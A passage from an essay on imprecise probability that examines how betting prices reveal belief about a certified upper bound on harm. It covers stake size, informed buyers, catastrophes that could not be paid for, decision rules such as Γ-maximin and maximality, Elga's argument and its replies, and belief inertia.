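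The theorem concerns incentives, and Singh and colleagues say that the licences do not physically stop anyone from deploying a system. The theorem assumes that a provider knows its own evidence distribution and cares about its expected profit. A provider that misjudges its system, or is willing to lose 15 to get into the market, can still enter. The licence also pays according to the recorded evidence, so if a harm is too rare to appear in 280 runs, a dangerous provider can expect almost as much profit as a safe one.

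## Large stakes, informed buyers and harms that could not be paid for

An operator with an upper probability of .015 for harm would sell one harm ticket for .016. If they valued money linearly, they would also sell a million tickets for 16,000, and would then owe a million if a fire broke out. Few people value money linearly, so most people's selling price depends on how much they stand to lose as well as on what they believe about the plant.

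### How the price rises with the number of tickets

Suppose the seller has £1m and each ticket pays £1. They value wealth by its logarithm, a standard model of caution in which halving your money is as bad as doubling it is good. They will sell n tickets at a price of μ each if the sale raises the expected logarithm of their wealth under every model of the plant. Model 2 is the least favourable to a seller, so with W = 1,000,000 the lowest acceptable price solves

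$$.985 \ln\left(1 + \frac{n\mu}{W}\right) + .015 \ln\left(1 - \frac{n(1-\mu)}{W}\right) = 0.$$

| Tickets sold | Lowest price per ticket |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | .0150 |
| 100,000 | .0158 |
| 500,000 | .0206 |
| 1,000,000 | .0475 |
| 2,000,000 | just over .50 |

The seller's opinion of the plant is the same in every row. Someone who knew only the price for a million tickets would overestimate the seller's upper probability of harm by a factor of three. Beyond a million tickets, the seller has to collect enough in advance to survive a payout, and the price climbs towards 1.

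### Paying in lottery tickets

Walley's remedy is to change the currency. Zaffalon and Miranda trace the idea back to Savage and Smith. Suppose a lottery has one prize and a million numbered tickets, and the harm ticket pays 1,000 of these instead of money. A person who holds k lottery tickets has an expected utility of

$$\frac{k}{1{,}000{,}000}\,u(\text{prize}) + \left(1 - \frac{k}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)u(\text{no prize}),$$

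which rises by the same amount with each extra ticket, however the person feels about money. An agent who trades on the plant's credal set would sell the harm ticket for anything above 15 lottery tickets. Smith's own version, which *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment* singles out for praise, puts a small diamond in a block of beeswax, so that a share of the wax is a chance of getting the diamond.

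This makes .015 meaningful as a ratio, but it doesn't commit anyone to a million sales. An agent who owns 100,000 lottery tickets and sells harm tickets at 16 would lose 984 on each harm ticket after a fire, so they can honour at most 101 sales.

The device also assumes that people value chances in proportion to their size. The economist Maurice Allais challenged this in 1953 with choices in which, for example, raising a chance from 99 per cent to certainty seems worth more than raising it from 10 to 11 per cent. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, point out that theories in which rewards are lotteries also face Allais's problem. They prefer to express payoffs in money and give up linearity.

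### Theories without scaling

Pelessoni and Vicig make a smaller change. In the coherence condition, a buyer could choose any quantities of the agent's trades. In their convex previsions, the quantities must add up to 1, and the buyer compares the resulting average with one unit of another trade. They call a convex prevision "centred" if it also gives a price of 0 to a gamble that always pays 0. Centred prices satisfy

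$$\overline{P}(\lambda f) \geq \lambda \overline{P}(f) \quad \text{for } \lambda > 1,$$

so the price per ticket can rise with quantity but never fall. The cautious seller's prices have this form. If two trades each leave the expected logarithm of wealth no lower than before, so does a half-and-half mixture of them, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards.

Giving up scaling does not make contradictory bounds acceptable. The operator who adopted .010 for harm and .985 for a normal finish still loses .0025 for certain by selling half a ticket of each kind, and centred convexity rules out bounds that allow a sure loss. But the contradiction changes the implied bounds much less. Under the ordinary theory, it implied a harm bound of 0, and 180 pairs of tickets lowered the bound on an unrelated flood to .10. With quantities that add up to 1, the harm bound stays at .010 and the flood bound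 falls only from 1 to .9975. Pelessoni and Vicig also show that the size of the sure loss, here .0025, is the smallest amount that removes the loss when added to every selling price. Adding it gives .0125 and .9875, the same as the first of the two automatic repairs described earlier.

Miranda and Zaffalon replace the rule about sums as well as the one about multiples. They use a closure operator, a function that takes the gambles an agent has accepted and returns all the gambles that the agent is thereby committed to accept. It has to meet three conditions:

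- The result includes everything the agent started with.
- Accepting more gambles never removes a commitment.
- Applying the operator a second time adds nothing.

One such operator combines gambles on the scale of a utility function. For the cautious seller, considering only trades that leave them solvent, the combination of f and g is

$$f \oplus g = f + g + \frac{fg}{W}.$$

Suppose they sell 500,000 tickets at .021, which gains £10,500 after a normal finish and loses £489,500 after harm. They would refuse to double this sale, because that would risk £979,000. But they are committed to accepting the sale combined with itself on the new scale, which gains about £21,110 or loses about £739,390. The loss is smaller than £979,000 because the second sale takes the same fraction of what they have left after the first, rather than another £489,500.

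The drawback of this generality, as Miranda and Zaffalon acknowledge, is that beliefs and values can no longer always be separated. An investor may not mind, but a regulator needs the seller's belief on its own to know how likely a fire is. We can recover that belief from the table above only because we know the seller's wealth and utility function.

### What an offer to buy reveals

A stranger who offers .016 for a harm ticket may simply want insurance, but a maintenance engineer who makes the same offer may have seen a cracked valve. Suppose that staff notice warning signs before half of all harmful runs and before 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that they bid only when they have noticed something. Under model 2, the probability of harm given a bid from a member of staff is

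$$\frac{.015 \times .5}{.015 \times .5 + .985 \times .01} \approx .43.$$

The seller should therefore ask the engineer for at least .43. If one bidder in ten is an insider of this kind and the other nine would bid anyway, a bid from an unknown person raises the probability only to .0158.

De Finetti acknowledged that better-informed opponents were a problem for his definition of probability. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, studies how much of people's reluctance to bet could be explained by this problem. In his main example, two people consider a bet on an election after each has seen some private evidence. They would bet whenever their opinions differed if neither had such evidence, but with it they bet only if one person's prior odds are more than four times the other's, because each knows that the other's willingness to bet is evidence against their own side.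 Both people have exact probabilities, yet there is a range of odds at which each refuses to bet either way. So a gap between someone's buying and selling prices doesn't prove that their beliefs are imprecise.

Morris also finds that when there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence, a slightly better price can make a person less willing to trade. For example, a seller might accept .016 for a harm ticket but refuse .017, because only a buyer with alarming evidence would pay the higher price. This is a problem for the behavioural definition of an upper probability, which assumes that anyone who would sell at one price would also sell at a higher one.

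One solution is to post several prices with a limit on each. In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) lets a bettor give each price a confidence weight, which is the fraction of their total stake they would risk at that price. Suppose a seller can afford to lose 1,000 units and makes three offers. A buyer may take one offer in full or a mixture whose shares add up to 1.

| Price per ticket | Most tickets sold | Most the seller can lose | Buyer's probability of harm |
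|---|---|---|---|
| .016 | 102 | 100 | .016 to .058 |
| .05 | 526 | 500 | .058 to .309 |
| .20 | 1,250 | 1,000 | above .309 |

The last column shows which buyers expect to gain most from each offer. A buyer who thinks harm has a probability of .04 takes the cheap tickets, while one who is almost sure of a fire pays .20 to buy more tickets. The choice reveals roughly what the buyer believes, and the seller has set the prices in advance to allow for this. The price rises with quantity, as it does with the cautious seller, but this seller raises it out of suspicion rather than fear of ruin.

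Some buyers could cause the harm themselves. Suppose starting a fire would leave an employee 500 units worse off, counting the risk of prison. A ticket that pays 400 if there is a fire would not make starting one worthwhile, but a ticket that pays 1,000 would. The seller should want nearly 1,000 for the second ticket, and selling it would make the plant more dangerous. A sceptic therefore has good reason to test certified bounds with bets on paper, where winning pays nothing. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, notes that people may be reluctant to offer bets on events that others control.

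He also accepts that secrecy or deception could lead people to post prices that differ from their true limits, "whatever 'true' might mean". Modelling those motives would require another game with its own rules, then another, without end, so he starts from what people are willing to reveal. That seems reasonable for a theory of markets, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know what the seller is holding back.

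In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) criticise much of the literature on sets of probabilities by appealing to people's suspicion of the bets they are offered. Much of that literature begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. In their version, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people are misapplying a rule that is sensible outside the laboratory, where bets may come from someone who knows more or can change the odds, so "the fact that they are offered tends to be bad news". They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96 per cent of the subjects who could combine probabilities correctly were indifferent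 to the unknown ratio, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't disliked it.

This is a serious objection to inferring a credal set from the bets people refuse. It has less force against the plant's bounds, because the gap between .008 and .015 comes from three models that the verifier compared before anyone made an offer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also exclude theories of incomplete preference from their criticism, and Walley's theory is one of these, since it allows an agent to be undecided. But their argument does show that a bound computed from models is not a standing offer to everyone. Someone who adopts the .015 bound can consistently refuse the engineer's offer of .016, because that offer is new evidence.

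### When harm changes what money is worth

Large stakes and informed buyers both raise the seller's price, so a regulator who mistakes the price for a probability will be too cautious. Problems with payment can lower the price, which is more dangerous because the regulator may then not be cautious enough.

Suppose an extra unit of money is worth $m_N$ to the seller after a normal finish and $m_H$ after harm. If harm has probability p, selling a small ticket for μ is worthwhile when $(1-p)\,m_N\,\mu$ is greater than $p\,m_H(1-\mu)$. The lowest acceptable price is therefore

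$$\mu = \frac{p\,m_H}{p\,m_H + (1-p)\,m_N}.$$

Nau (1999) calls this kind of number a risk-neutral probability, because it is the probability we would infer from someone's bets if we wrongly assumed money was worth the same to them in every outcome. The table shows its value when p is .015.

| Value of money after harm, compared with a normal finish | Selling price |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | .13 |
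| The same | .015 |
| A tenth as much | .0015 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The first row might describe a neighbour whose house would burn down, and the last row a seller who would die in the fire and has no heirs. That seller would accept any positive price for the ticket, as would someone who had proved that harm was impossible. Sellers would also accept any positive price for a ticket on a catastrophe that would kill everyone or destroy the currency. Buyers would have no use for the winnings, so the market price of such tickets would be near 0 however likely the catastrophe was.

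More trading does not solve this. Nau has experts bet with one another until their prices agree, and observes that an outsider still can't separate their probabilities from the value they place on money. A price of .0015 could come from someone who thinks the probability of harm is .0015, or from someone who thinks it is .015 but would have little use for money if the harm occurred. He adds that the combined number is often enough to make good decisions. This works when the decision is about money, but a safety limit applies to the probability alone.

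Bankruptcy can distort the price even if everyone survives. Suppose a company with assets of 10 units sells a harm ticket that pays 1,000. If there is a fire, it hands over everything it has and so loses only 10. Selling is worthwhile for the company at any price above .152, since .985 × .152 is about .015 × 10, whereas a seller who could pay in full would need more than 15. A sensible buyer would pay very little for the company's ticket, but a regulator who took its low price as evidence of safety would underestimate the danger by a factor of about a hundred.

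Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help if the harm also destroys the prize. According to *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment*, Savage made this point when he noted that Smith's diamond could not be a neutral currency for exploring opinions about the future of the diamond market.

### Paying before the catastrophe

A better solution is to require payment before the outcome is known. By conjugacy, selling a harm ticket for 16 is the same trade as buying a no-harm ticket for 984. The two are no longer equivalent if nobody can pay after harm. The seller of the harm ticket then gives up nothing, but the buyer of the no-harm ticket has already handed over 984 units, which the other side can spend before harm makes money useless.

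This makes the bet real, but it measures belief poorly over long periods. Suppose the no-harm ticket pays 1,000 in ten years and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A certain payment of 1,000 would be worth about 614 today. With a .015 probability of catastrophe, the ticket is worth about 605. An interest rate of 5.16 per cent would also lower the value of the certain payment to about 605, so a small disagreement about interest rates could hide the whole effect. The ticket's price also depends on whether the other side will still be solvent and honest in ten years.

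Liability insurance is the closest thing to a real market in harm tickets, and ordinary policies address the same three problems. Insurers cap the payout, which limits their stake. Because customers know more about the risk and can affect it, insurers question them about their systems and leave them with part of each loss. Insurers also hold capital against claims, and often exclude losses that could hit too many customers at once. In 2025 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that adopts such a clause is declining to quote a price, which it could do with almost any belief about the risk, so the exclusion doesn't show that its upper probability of harm is high. Even when an insurer does quote a price, the premium includes administrative costs and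 profit, and the policy covers the customer's legal liability, which may be much less than the harm.

### Hypothetical bets

The usual defence is that nobody has to place the bets. We can ask what a person would charge if the buyer were ignorant, the stakes were small and someone could pay afterwards. This works well for a fire at the plant, because we can imagine a bank in another city that holds the money and settles the ticket, and imagining the bank doesn't change how likely a fire is.

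Even ordinary bets can interfere with the belief they are supposed to measure. Ramsey, who helped found the betting interpretation, admitted that offering a bet may change a person's opinion. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that this undermines the interpretation itself. Whether someone would accept a bet depends on their degree of belief once they are offered it, which may differ from their present one. The engineer's bid is a clear case, because the seller would charge the engineer .43 although the seller's present upper probability is .015.

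In the engineer's case, we can remove the interference by supposing that a computer generates offers at random. But if we suppose that a bank survives to pay out a bet on total catastrophe, and that the winner survives to spend the money, the catastrophe was not total. The seller has then priced a milder event, which may be more or less likely than the one we asked about.

*The Dispositional Account of Credence* is one of the more careful defences of the link between belief and betting. It defines a person's degrees of belief by the numbers they would give in the closest possible situations where somebody asks them to bet, with their evidence, preferences and rationality unchanged. If asked how likely it is that there is a tin of sardines in a neighbour's cupboard, you might say .356 in one such situation and .357 in another for no particular reason, and this variation makes your belief imprecise.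 The account is only loosely related to Walley's, since it doesn't use a gap between buying and selling prices.

The condition about preferences is a problem for bets on catastrophes. A person who has no use for money after the end of the world will still have no use for it in the closest situation where we offer the bet, so their price will be near 0 there too. To get an informative price, we would have to imagine them with different preferences, but the definition requires their preferences to stay the same.

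The same paper considers a person who refuses to bet on moral grounds, and suggests including choices that are not openly bets, such as whether to walk or run for a train. This is more promising, because someone who worries about a catastrophe may pay for a shelter, support a ban or refuse to work on a project before any harm occurs. But such choices also depend on how bad the person thinks the catastrophe would be. Someone who would pay up to 15 for a safety device that removes the whole risk might think that harm has a probability of .015 and would cost them 1,000, or a probability of .0015 and would cost them 10,000.

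Others deny that belief is a disposition to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the means of eliciting it, and allows that some beliefs may be impossible to elicit even in principle. On this view, a worthless ticket just fails to reveal what its seller believes. Someone who would sell a bet on extinction at any price can still think extinction is likely, and can say so.

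I find this more convincing for harms that nobody could pay for, since a person who expects a catastrophe plainly differs from one who doesn't, even if both would sell the ticket for a penny. But it doesn't explain what makes a belief .015 instead of .020 when no bet can show the difference. A verifier can partly avoid that question, because it calculates its number from a credal set, and the calculation is the same whether or not anyone could settle the ticket. The question is harder for an adopter to avoid, because being willing to sell a ticket on such a harm above .015 is no evidence that they accept the bound.

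## What a certified bound leaves undecided about acting

An operator who adopts the plant's credal set still has to decide whether to run the plant. Suppose a run is worth 1 unit, harm reduces that value by c units, and leaving the plant idle is worth 0. The expected value of a run is then 1 − c × p(H).

| Cost of harm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .50 | .25 | .60 |
| 80 | .20 | −.20 | .36 |
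| 130 | −.30 | −.95 | −.04 |

Running the plant pays the same as selling c harm tickets for 1/c each, because the operator collects 1 and pays out c if harm occurs. When harm costs 50, the price per ticket is .02, so an agent who would sell at any price above .015 is committed to preferring running the plant to leaving it idle. When harm costs 130, the price is about .0077, which is below the agent's buying price of .008, so the agent is committed to leaving the plant idle. When harm costs 80, the price is .0125, which is between the agent's buying and selling prices, so the agent isn't committed to either choice.

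The prices determine whether to run the plant whenever harm costs less than about 67 or more than 125. But the verifier's proof doesn't include the cost of harm, so someone has to supply it. If the operator puts the cost of a fire at 50 and the neighbours put it at 80, the same credal set commits the operator to a run and leaves the neighbours undecided. The comparison also covers only two options, running the plant and leaving it idle, so an agent who prefers a run might prefer a third option even more.

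### Three rules for the undecided case

With a single distribution, an agent can work out the expected value of each option and choose the highest. With several distributions, the agent needs a further rule. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines the main candidates, including these three:

- Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin"): find the lowest expected value of each option and choose the option for which it is highest.
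- E-admissibility: allow any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set.
- Maximality: reject an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution.

When the loss from harm is 80, an operator following Γ-maximin leaves the plant idle because 0 is better than −.20. The other two rules allow either choice. Those two rules always agree when there are only two options, so we need a third to tell them apart. The operator could, for example, run the plant at half scale, which would gain .45 and halve the loss from harm to 40.

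| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | .20 | −.20 | .36 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| Half-scale run | .05 | −.15 | .13 | Rejects | Rejects | Allows |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chooses | Allows | Allows |

The half-scale run is not the best option under any of the models or their mixtures, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it, because the full run is worse under model 2 and the idle plant is worse under models 1 and 3. This apparent weakness of maximality disappears if the operator's options include tossing a fair coin between a full run and an idle plant. The coin toss has expected values of .10, −.10 and .18, which beat the half-scale run by .05 under every model, so maximality then rejects the half-scale run too.

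Maximality stays closest to Walley's prices. One option beats another under every distribution exactly when the agent would pay something to exchange the second for the first, so the rule rejects only options the agent is already committed to trading away. Γ-maximin adds a policy of caution. A gatekeeper that approves a run only when the bound on harm is below .0125 is in effect applying Γ-maximin with harm counted as a loss of 80. That policy may be sensible for a dangerous plant, but someone has to choose it, and a person with the same credal set could choose differently. For example, an optimist who compared the options' highest expected values would pick the full run.

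Some rules are too weak to be useful. Interval dominance, for example, rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Chandler shows that this rule can allow an option that is worse than another whatever happens. It would let the operator pay a pointless fee of .10 before a full run, because the resulting range of −.30 to .26 overlaps the ranges of the other options.

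### A worst-case rule in machine learning

Recent work in machine learning also needs a rule for acting on a credal set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that gives a range of probabilities for each possible answer. The ranges are wide when few training examples resemble the current case and narrow when many do. The classifier then applies Γ-maximin to choose a single prediction, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. This aims to reduce the average loss in, say, the worst 5 per cent of cases, a quantity called conditional value-at-risk. In tests on classification and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions and reduced average performance only slightly.

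The method's two settings are how well a distribution must fit the data to stay in the set and what share of the worst cases counts. With both at one extreme, the rule relies on a single best estimate. With the first setting at the opposite extreme, it guards against every outcome, however improbable. The data don't determine how averse to bad outcomes the user should be.

A rule of this kind can even reverse a decision that the prices had settled. When harm costs 50, for example, the prices commit the agent to a run. Under model 2, the worst 5 per cent of runs consist of the 1.5 per cent that end in harm, with a net loss of 49 each, and another 3.5 per cent that gain 1 each. Their average loss is 14, so an operator who judged by this figure would leave the plant idle.

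Löhr and colleagues note that conditional value-at-risk is itself a coherent upper prevision. At the 5 per cent level, it is the highest expected loss obtainable by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20 and reducing others to compensate. This raises the probability of harm from .015 to .30. An operator who uses it will therefore sell harm tickets only above .30, so .015 is not really the operator's selling price.

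### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that no good rule exists for acting on a set of probabilities. He concludes that a perfectly rational person would have a single probability for every claim. His argument relies on two bets, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates for a coin of unknown bias.

| | Heads | Tails |
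|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you answer, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about the coin in between, and you value money linearly. Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets would be irrational, because accepting both would guarantee you a gain of 5.

If you have a single probability p of heads, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has one of 25p − 10. You accept A if p is below .6 and B if p is above .4, so you never refuse both bets. Now suppose your probabilities of heads range from .1 to .8. The expected value of A then ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of B from −7.5 to 10. If you may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value under at least one of these probabilities, you may refuse A and then refuse B.

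An agent at the plant can miss a certain gain in the same way. Suppose someone offers to buy a harm ticket that pays 1,000 for 13, and then offers to sell an identical ticket for 11. An agent with a buying price of 8 and a selling price of 15 may decline both offers and so miss a certain gain of 2. Because the offers come one at a time, this agent never gets to choose the two trades as a bundle, as the buyer of De Finetti and Savage's 200 tickets can.

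Elga then considers rules that would prevent the double refusal. Under one, you bet as if your probability were the midpoint of your range, here .45, so you would value a ticket that pays $100 on heads at exactly $45. He objects that if your evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is also too vague to support an exact price.

Another rule narrows your range of probabilities when you act. Refusing A would leave you with probabilities of heads from .6 to .8, and you would then accept B. But the rule makes you change your opinion without new evidence. In Elga's example, someone who can't decide between a rain poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

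The remaining rules apply to the whole sequence. One might require you to form a plan when you refuse A and then follow it by accepting B. Another might require you to avoid irrational sequences even when each step is permissible. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in the first case while leaving her free to refuse it in the second.

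### Replies to Elga

Elga assumed that Γ-maximin could also lead an agent to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against him in *Unsharp sharpness*. Chandler proves that an agent who follows it will accept at least one bet if they know their own probabilities and are sure that they will remember their first choice and follow the rule again.

With probabilities of heads from .1 to .8, the reasoning starts from the second choice.

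1. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, and refusing it has a lowest expected value of −5. You will accept B.
2. If you have refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −7.5, and refusing it is worth 0. You will refuse B.
3. When you consider A, you are therefore choosing between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so you accept it.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded the point. He added that the rule can make people pay to avoid relevant information, as dilation did in the pressure gauge example.

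Chandler also proves that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit you to refuse both bets. Suppose you think you are equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever you do about A. If the probability of heads is .8, refusing A is worth 5 on average and accepting it is worth 0, so E-admissibility lets you refuse A. When B arrives, you may refuse it too, because refusing is best under the distribution that gives heads a probability of .1, even though no single distribution makes both refusals best.

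Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept this result. Elga reports that Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. When it was suggested that refusing both sides of a bet is cowardly, Teddy Seidenfeld answered that "cowards may be rational". In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule may permit refusing both bets, and they point out that Elga's reasoning would also show that all goods are comparable.

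Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Paris that pays €50,000 against a job in Lagos. She may reasonably swap Paris for Lagos, and later swap Lagos for the same Paris job at €49,000, which leaves her €1,000 worse off than when she started. This shows that she should watch the sequence of her choices, but it doesn't seem to show that she had an exact ranking of the two jobs all along.

### Mahtani's objection about unpredictable choices

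The defence of Γ-maximin works only if you can predict how you will respond to bet B. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that people with imprecise probabilities typically can't do this. Suppose your probability of rain on some distant day ranges from .1 to .8, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. You will reliably buy it for $0.05 and refuse it for $0.90. At $0.45 you might decide on a whim and could easily have decided the other way. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar you have glimpsed holds at least 150 sweets.

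She therefore makes Elga's challenge harder to meet. A good rule must forbid refusing both bets, but it must also allow for the instability that made us call the person's probabilities imprecise. Permissive rules fail the first test, and Γ-maximin fails the second because it settles nearly every choice in advance. The rules about plans and sequences might pass both, since they could let people waver except when they know a series of bets is coming. But their defenders still have to answer Elga's objection about Sally.

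Mahtani also sees a problem with Elga's own solution. Almost everyone's betting is unstable in this way, so if rationality required stable betting, sensible people would be irrational most of the time. They would be irrational in the ordinary sense of the word, because refusing both bets is an ordinary blunder, not a failure to meet some technical ideal.

Mahtani's objection has less force against software. A gatekeeper that always applies Γ-maximin is predictable, and she allows that a person who adopted a fixed policy for undecided cases might be stable too. But that stability would come from the policy someone chose, and the credal set would be the same under a different policy.

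### What Elga's argument means for the operator

Elga's argument doesn't affect the commitment to sell harm tickets above .015, because it concerns only bets that the prices leave open. It shows that an agent who treats each undecided case separately can miss a certain gain. An organisation can avoid this more easily than Sally can. If the operator knows that both offers are coming, they can compare whole plans before the first offer arrives and program the gatekeeper to carry out the chosen plan. Accepting both offers beats refusing both by 2 under every model, so refusing both is ruled out even under maximality. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the operator may still miss the gain, but Elga's charge of irrationality doesn't apply, since it assumes that the agent knew about both offers from the start.

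Elga's conclusion also doesn't settle whether the operator should run the plant when the loss from harm is 80. An operator who assigned harm an exact probability of .011 would expect a run to be worth .12 and would go ahead. One who assigned it .014 would expect a run to be worth −.12 and would leave the plant idle. Elga says the same evidence may permit more than one exact probability, so his view could allow both decisions. Neither .011 nor .014 is an upper bound under all three models.

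### Why a high bound does not predict harm

The certificate gives no lower bound on the probability of harm, so if harm means a loss of 80, a run could be worth anything from −.20 to 1 to someone with no other information. An upper bound alone can commit its adopter to a run if the loss from harm is small enough, but it can never commit them to leaving the plant idle, however high the bound is.

A high bound is not a forecast, as two more plants illustrate. Plant X has a new design whose probability of harm per run is either .30 or .001, and nobody has evidence about which. Plant Y has a long record that puts this probability between .04 and .05.

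| | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm | Expected value of a run when harm costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant X | .001 | .30 | −23 to .92 |
| Plant Y | .04 | .05 | −3 to −2.2 |

X has the higher bound, but only Y's prices commit an agent to keeping the plant idle. X's prices leave the decision open. An operator who follows Γ-maximin would keep both plants idle and, if forced to run one, would choose Y. This may be a reasonable precaution against a very bad outcome at X, but it doesn't mean that such an outcome is likely.

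X's bound may stay at .30 even if the plant runs safely for years. If the credal set includes every way of dividing probability between the two possibilities, it includes a distribution that puts all its probability on .30. Harmless runs can't change that distribution's prediction, just as they couldn't change those of the three plant models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia, and quotes Walley's view that such models are too trivial to be of much practical use, while models slightly short of complete ignorance can learn. For example, if no distribution gives the dangerous possibility a weight above .99, a hundred harmless runs bring the bound down to about .001.

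To show that a plant is dangerous, a verifier has to prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. If harm carries a loss of 80, a certificate that this probability is at least .013 would commit anyone who adopts it to leaving the plant idle. An upper bound of .30 cannot commit them to that.
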